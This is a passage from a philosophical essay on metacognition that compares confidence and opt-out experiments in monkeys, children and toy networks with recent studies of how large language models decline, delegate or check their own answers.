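Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, removed this difference by using bets placed after the answer, like those Kornell's monkeys had made. In 25 autistic and 25 neurotypical children and adolescents, the correlation between betting and reporting confidence was −0.001. The autistic group again had less accurate confidence reports, and the groups again did not differ significantly on the task without words. But the bets share the problem with payments. A high bet won or lost 30 points and a low one 10, so the high bet was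 better on average whenever the answer was more than 50% likely to be correct. A low bet therefore indicated either caution or that the participant suspected a mistake.

A second experiment in the same paper is more informative, because it does not depend on differences between individuals. Four groups, totalling 160 adults, either bet or reported confidence, with or without a second "mindreading" task of listening to short phrases and identifying what the speaker was feeling. The mindreading task made confidence reports much less accurate but had no significant effect on the bets. In a third experiment, listeners who only had to identify the speaker's sex reported their confidence about as accurately as people with no second task, so distraction alone does not seem to explain the result. However, the scores varied widely. On a scale where 1 means that confidence is as informative as performance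 on the main task would predict, the group that reported confidence while doing the mindreading task averaged 0.02, with a standard deviation of almost 4.

A near-zero correlation, if reliable, would be evidence against the two tasks drawing mainly on one ability that varies from person to person. But the tasks could still have something in common. Reading small print and threading a needle both require good eyesight, but among people with perfect eyesight, skill at one might not predict skill at the other. A correlation also cannot show what any of the states involved are about.

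Carruthers and Williams accept that implicit and explicit metacognition might be separate capacities, but see little reason to believe it. They add that anyone who took this view would have to stop treating monkeys' abilities as a first step towards human self-awareness. Proust already separates procedural from conceptual metacognition, so a weak correlation between scores on the two is less of a problem for her theory, unless people rely mostly on the procedural kind when they report confidence, in which case the scores should be related.

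Even the proposed mechanisms overlap. Nicholson and colleagues (2020) suggest that an easy judgement produces a pleasant feeling, which makes a high bet attractive. Proust also appeals to fluency (ease of processing) and feeling. Unlike Proust, Nicholson and colleagues count only awareness that processing is easy as metacognitive, not the ease itself or the feeling it causes.

### Three networks

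Three small networks show how much a system can do with precision without our having to say that it judges itself. Each must classify boxes as dense (true value 1) or sparse (true value −1).

Network A uses precision only to weight its errors. Its estimate starts at 0 with a precision of 1. In good light, a signal of 0.4 also has a precision of 1, so the gain is 1/2 and the estimate moves to 0.2. In dim light, the signal's precision is 0.25, so the gain is 1/5 and the estimate moves only to 0.08. The network outputs "dense" in both cases because precision changes how far the estimate moves but not its direction.

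**Network B** also uses precision to decide whether to answer. It combines the signal *u* with its precision to calculate the probability that the box is dense, 1 / (1 + e^(−2π*u*)), and opts out if neither answer is at least 60% likely to be correct. With the same signal of 0.4, this probability is 69% in good light, so the network answers "dense", but only 55% in dim light, so it opts out. It behaves like the monkeys, but it has no way of detecting a possible error after it has answered.

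**Network C** adds a separate readout with a second signal, as in Fleming and Daw's third model. In good light, it too answers "dense" to a signal of 0.4. But if the second signal is −1, the readout estimates only a 34% chance that this is correct, and the network can withdraw the answer.

None of the three philosophers has discussed these networks, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from what they say about animals and brains.

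| Network | Carruthers | Proust | Shea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weights errors | First-order | Not metacognition, because the weighting is automatic | Metacognitive if the precision is about the reliability of a representation |
| B: also opts out | First-order, as an appraisal of risk | Closer, but it lacks feelings and cues from how processing runs | The same as for A |
| C: predicts its mistakes | Metarepresentation only if the readout is about the answer and not just the box | Monitors its own cognition, but still has no known feelings | Metarepresentation, if the readout's function is to detect wrong answers |

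The step from Network A to Network B matters most to Proust, because Network B chooses whether to continue a cognitive task. It changes nothing for Carruthers, since Network B can compare the expected results of its options, as the monkey in the worked example did. It changes little for Shea, because if the precision estimate represents the reliability of another representation, it already does so in Network A, where it only weights errors.

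Network C is the hardest for Carruthers to classify. A confidence of 34% in the answer "dense" could mean that the box is probably sparse, and the readout could treat the network's answer as one more clue about the box. Fleming and Daw describe the computation as equivalent to judging another person's performance. This comparison need not favour a metarepresentational reading, because if a friend looks at a box and calls it dense, I can become more confident that it is dense without thinking about the friend's mind.

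How the network uses the readout's output gives a reason to prefer the other reading. Suppose the output is 34% whether the network has answered "dense" or "sparse", and the network withdraws its answer in both cases. The two cases have a probable mistake in common, rather than a kind of box, and the output is useful because it detects mistakes. Shea makes the same kind of argument about reward prediction errors. It would also apply to a version of Network B that reduced its options to a single number for "how likely my best answer is to be correct". Opting out therefore does not guarantee a first-order reading, because both the wiring and the use of the number matter.

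There is also more than one way to build Network C. Like Fleming and Daw's equations, one version could estimate the hidden decision signal, which is one of the network's own states. Another could learn from experience that a second signal of −1 and the answer "dense" are followed by success 34% of the time. The two versions would give identical confidence ratings, but only the first would need to represent the state that produced the decision.

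### Adding noise inside the network

Noise from the world and noise from the network usually affect behaviour in the same way, so one test is to change one without the other. An experimenter could show a network the same images throughout and, on some trials, add random noise to its internal activity between the input and the decision.

Suppose the added noise raises the variance of the decision signal from 1 to 4, so that its true precision falls to 0.25. If the network's precision estimate stays at 1, a signal of 1 will make Network B 88% confident when the real probability of being correct is 62%. If the estimate also falls to 0.25, the network's confidence will fall to 62%. An estimate that represented only conditions outside the network should not change, because those conditions are the same.

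Fleming and Daw simulated the first outcome, in which a system has wrong beliefs about its own noise, and found various patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence. They also describe an experiment on people that comes close to the proposed test. Magnetic pulses over the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, changed people's confidence in correct answers without changing their accuracy. Confidence fell when the pulses favoured the response the person had not made and rose when they favoured the one the person had made. This shows that activity inside the brain can change confidence while the stimulus stays constant. The proposed test instead needs an intervention that makes performance worse, to see whether confidence falls too.

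Timing affects what a positive result would mean. A network that learns precision from its squared errors will eventually adjust to noise from any source. If half the trials have a variance of 1 and half have a variance of 4, in an unpredictable order, a single learned precision will settle at about 1/2.5, or 0.4, and be wrong on every trial. To adjust its estimate correctly from trial to trial, the network would need some immediate sign of the disturbance, such as unusual disagreement between units that normally respond alike.

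Even that would not show that the network distinguishes internal noise from noise in the image, because noisy images might cause the same disagreement. A better test would let the network choose between two ways to reduce noise. It could process the same image four times and average the results, which reduces only internal noise. Or it could request a brighter image, which in this example removes all the noise in the image but none of the internal noise.

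| Source of the noise | Variance now | After averaging four passes | With a brighter image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly internal (3 internal, 1 in the image) | 4 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Mostly in the image (1 internal, 3 in the image) | 4 | 3.25 | 1 |

A single precision estimate is 0.25 in both rows, so the network cannot use it to choose between the remedies. To choose correctly from the first trials, without having practised on these disturbances, a network would need to track the two sources separately. Proust drew the same distinction in the exchange about the experience of darkness.

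If the estimate did track the added noise, Carruthers could still reply that a state can be about noise in the network's circuits without being about any representation those circuits carry, just as a monkey's sense of its own weight is about the monkey but not about its mind. Answering him would require showing that the network uses the estimate to judge how accurate its signals are, and not merely how its parts are working. If the estimate ignored the added noise, the result would be even less decisive, because the estimate might be about the world, or it might be about the network's own signals and be wrong about them.

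## Opt-out tests on language models

Researchers have given opt-out tests to large language models, the artificial networks behind chatbots, and have altered the networks' internal activity during the tests. A language model predicts text by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

These models are not predictive coding networks, and they don't learn a precision for weighting their errors. If a model gives the answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, that number resembles the strength of the monkey's belief that a box is dense, and is not an estimate of how reliable a signal is. The experiments therefore can't show what precision estimates represent, but they can test the form of the argument, because they also raise the question of whether a system must represent its own state to decline questions it would get wrong.

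Models learn from human writing that includes many descriptions of doubt, so a sentence such as "I'm not sure" is poor evidence of what happens inside them. The animal method relies on choices instead. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) review both kinds of research and report that the field has no agreed definition of metacognition, and that models' confidence is generally only a weak to moderate guide to whether they are right.

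### Handing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. In the "Delegate Game", a model sees a hard question and either answers it or hands it to a fictional teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. The model also sees the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. Ackerman had already tested each model alone on the same questions, about science and obscure facts, so the design meets Hampton's four conditions.

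A model might delegate a question just because it looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

With these controls, many models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong when answering alone. The partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after accounting for the controls, was at most 0.3, or about 9% of the remaining variation. Delegation was more closely related to how widely a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The surface features often had as much influence as either measure, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models delegated more questions with numerical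 answers, although they were better than average at those.

Signal strength explains the remaining effect well, because when four answers share the probability, each may be weaker than a constant tendency to delegate. Ackerman tested one version of this explanation by having some models output only a decision to answer or delegate, so the answers couldn't compete directly with delegation. The effect shrank but generally remained, which counts against direct competition. A weak belief about the answer could still lead to delegation, and the controls can't exclude this because the spread of probabilities also measures signal strength.

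Ackerman's "Second Chance Game" seems to require more. Ackerman showed a model a question it had already answered, without showing its earlier answer, then told it that answer was wrong and asked it to choose another. To account for changes that would happen anyway, Ackerman compared this with a version in which the model was told its earlier answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, though at best about half as often as they should have. Random guessing, added noise or a preference for implausible answers could not explain the changes made by three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini), which tended to switch to what had been their second choice.

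Ackerman takes this as evidence that these models can anticipate their own answers. But a model could instead follow the rule "the obvious answer is wrong", which it might have learned from quizzes and lessons in its training text. It would then choose the second-best option without representing its earlier answer. Ackerman's tests do not exclude this possibility. A further test could tell a model that somebody else, who tends to give different answers, had been wrong. If the model still avoided the answer it would otherwise give, the rule would be the better explanation.

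### Difficulty for anyone or difficulty for the model

Hampton's distinction between public and private information suggests another test: whether a model's confidence predicts its own performance better than it predicts another model's. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to say in advance whether they could answer particular questions. On factual questions, the models seemed to share one scale of difficulty and to differ mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. After adjusting for overall ability, Moran and Whiting found that when one model said yes and another said no, the model that said yes was hardly more likely to do better.

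Mathematics looked like an exception, but only because some models worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

These results fit Perner's suggestion that an animal might just judge a trial to be difficult. A model could learn from its training text which kinds of question are hard. The shared scale might also explain some of Ackerman's correlations, because a guess about college-educated people captures only part of what makes a question hard for language models. But a yes or no is a coarse measure. Ackerman found that delegation usually followed the spread of a model's probabilities more closely than its stated confidence did, so a model's choices may reflect information that its statements leave out.

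### Changing the strength of an answer from inside

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led three studies of what happens inside the models. The first, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option, for declining to answer, and told the model to choose it if none of the others was clearly correct. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

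The probability GPT-4o assigned to its answer in the first round, calibrated to its actual success rate, predicted when it would decline to answer. At a probability of about 77%, it declined half the time. This probability had about ten times as much influence as any alternative Kumaran and colleagues measured. The alternatives included the question's wording, how easily they could find relevant text on Wikipedia, and how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options reordered. These controls are good evidence against surface cues, but they don't address the signal-strength explanation, because the measure of confidence was the output probability. The model was also instructed to look for a clearly correct option, not to examine its own doubt, which allows a first-order reading.

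Kumaran and colleagues then intervened on the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They first compared its activity on two sets of questions that it had answered correctly. In one set, the best answer had an average probability of 64% and declining had 12%. In the other, the figures were 29% and 27%. They took the difference between the two average patterns of activity, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity on new questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest setting in one direction, and 7.0% at the strongest setting in the other.

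About two-thirds of this effect came from a shift in probability between declining and the answers, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence. The experiment shows that something inside the model controls whether it declines, which no correlation could establish, but it does not show that this thing represents confidence. In the second set of questions, answering and declining were almost equally strong, and Carruthers's gatekeeper would withhold an answer in that situation. Adding the pattern might simply make one option stronger than the other, as a clearer percept would for the monkey.

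Kumaran and colleagues also told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the rule correctly. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%, where the rule required it to answer. The model would produce this pattern if it had learned to be more cautious when the stated number is higher and combined that caution with the strength of the answer.

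One result is evidence that output probability is not the whole explanation. In a separate step, the models saw their own answers and rated how likely each was to be correct. For all four models analysed, these ratings helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for output probability. Yet the ratings were worse than output probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Another first-order signal, such as how familiar the topic is, could explain both findings. Kumaran and colleagues say that their results are consistent with a separate evaluation of the answer but do not prove that there is one.

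### When help costs more than it can win

If a model appraises risk as Carruthers thinks monkeys do, its choices should also depend on the stakes. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let models either answer a question themselves or consult an expert of stated accuracy. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, but consulting the expert deducted *c* points. If a model's own chance of being right is *p* and the expert's is *a*, the model should consult the expert only when *p* is less than *a* − *c*.

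| Cost of help | When to ask an expert who is 80% accurate | When to ask an expert who is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If *p* is below 80% | If *p* is below 95% |
| 0.1 | If *p* is below 70% | If *p* is below 85% |
| 0.8 | Never | If *p* is below 15% |
| 1.5 | Never | Never |

When asking the expert deducts 1.5 points, a model that asks ends up with −0.5 points even if the expert is right, while a model that answers wrongly on its own gets 0. All seven models that You and colleagues studied most closely still asked, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate at this deduction was clearly above 5% for 28 models and above 50% for 16. The seven models also barely responded to the expert's accuracy. When there was no deduction, raising the accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by at least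 42 percentage points, but the largest increase was 5.6.

The same seven models did ask for help more often when they were less confident. They show the pattern that psychologists look for in animals, but not the sensitivity to stakes that monkeys showed when they could cash out their tokens. This behaviour does not fit well with Carruthers's risk appraisal, or with a sensible decision based on an accurate judgement of one's own chances. It fits better with a learned habit of asking for help when an answer is weak, which needs no metarepresentation.

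Part of the problem was arithmetic. In a separate task, You and colleagues gave the models all the numbers, and the models picked the better option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. This rose to at least 83.4% when the models were given the expected score of each option.

Some models do respond to risk in simpler tasks. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the instructions described one answer as risky, all three models became less willing to give it. Carruthers would expect this of a system that appraises its actions. The result is weaker evidence about self-monitoring, because a model could avoid a risky answer to the same degree whether or not it was sure.

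### Checking an answer after giving it

Kumaran's other two studies concern what happens after a model has answered, where a separate readout could matter more. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma produces a confidence rating. They found that Gemma evaluates its answer at the line break just after the answer, before it has processed any request for a rating, and retrieves that evaluation later.

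In one experiment, copying a language model's internal activity at the line break from a low-confidence answer to one question into a high-confidence answer to another lowered the stated confidence, although the second question and its answer stayed the same. Changing the activity just before the answer, where the model selects its first token, had no such effect. Output probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. This is strong evidence that stated confidence is more than a readout of the signal that produced the answer.

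Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Output probabilities could not be used to distinguish wrong answers that Gemma would accept from those it would reject. Given one of each, its stated confidence predicted which it would reject 74% of the time, and its activity at the line break did so 96% of the time.

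The activity at the line break also affects the judgement. When Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to detect errors. Restoring only the original activity at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing only this activity did not impair error detection, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

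Gemma therefore resembles Network C, which could conclude that its answer was probably wrong. A single signal of strength can't explain this, but a first-order explanation still could. By the time Gemma checks its answer, the answer is part of the text it is reading. If it has written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it could reject that answer because it represents Canberra as the capital. This explanation is first-order because what Gemma represents is a country and its cities.

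In a further test that supports this reading, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma check wrong answers it had not given. It detected these more easily than its own mistakes, even when the answers it had not given were plausible. The same check seems to work on any answer, whoever wrote it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it rates as likely to be correct. Still, Gemma could produce this result without representing the answer as its own.

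### Labels for internal activity

In a more direct test, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*) showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a series of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. Each sentence had a label, 0 or 1, that depended on the internal activity it produced in the model along one chosen direction. The model then had to label a new sentence or produce activity that matched a given label.

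With enough examples, the models learned to do both to some extent. They did best when the chosen direction corresponded to the difference between moral and immoral sentences, and worse when the direction had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in activity. They controlled their activity much better when they wrote a sentence themselves than when the sentence was fixed.

These results may not be direct evidence of self-monitoring. Each label depends on activity that the sentence produces, so a model could learn which kinds of sentence get a 1, as it would if a person had chosen the labels. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim to have found an ability beyond ordinary learning from examples. Control with a fixed sentence is harder to explain by word choice but, as with attention, control need not involve representation.

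A better control would change the model's activity while keeping the text the same. Liu and colleagues describe experiments that do this by inserting the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and testing whether the model can identify it. Models sometimes can, but the ability is fragile. Since the text contains no clue to the concept, surface cues can't explain the successes. A model might still name the concept only because the insertion made that word more likely, so cases in which it first reports that something unusual is present are more informative.

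### What Proust and Shea would require

Proust and Shea set out their criteria before these experiments, so applying them to language models is an inference. Like Network B, a model that declines a question comes closer to Proust's procedural metacognition than precision weighting does. The spread of its probabilities also resembles one of Koriat's cues, the number of competing answers.

The models do less well on the steps by which Proust thinks animals learn to use such cues. In one of You and colleagues' tests, an outside program decided when a model should consult an expert. The program scored no better using the model's confidence on each question than using only the model's average accuracy. In Proust's terms, the confidence ratings had too little resolution for that decision. When help guaranteed a loss, the models also failed to weigh their uncertainty against that loss, which is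 what Proust thinks feelings are for. The models have no known feelings, so they would not meet Proust's full conditions even if their choices improved.

On Shea's view, the best candidate for a metarepresentation is the activity that Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break. This activity depends on how well the answer fits the question, and later steps use it to accept or reject the answer. If it means "that answer is wrong", its accuracy depends on the answer's content, as Shea's test requires. The test does not require the answer to be the model's own, or even inside the model, since a remark about the price on a tag also passes.

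On theories such as Pain and Mann's, the activity also needs a function, which training could supply. Human writing contains many corrections, and a model that registers a wrong answer will be better at predicting the correction that follows. The function would be to track mistakes in a text, whoever made them, which fits Gemma's success with answers it had not given. The activity could then represent a representation without being a way for the model to monitor itself.
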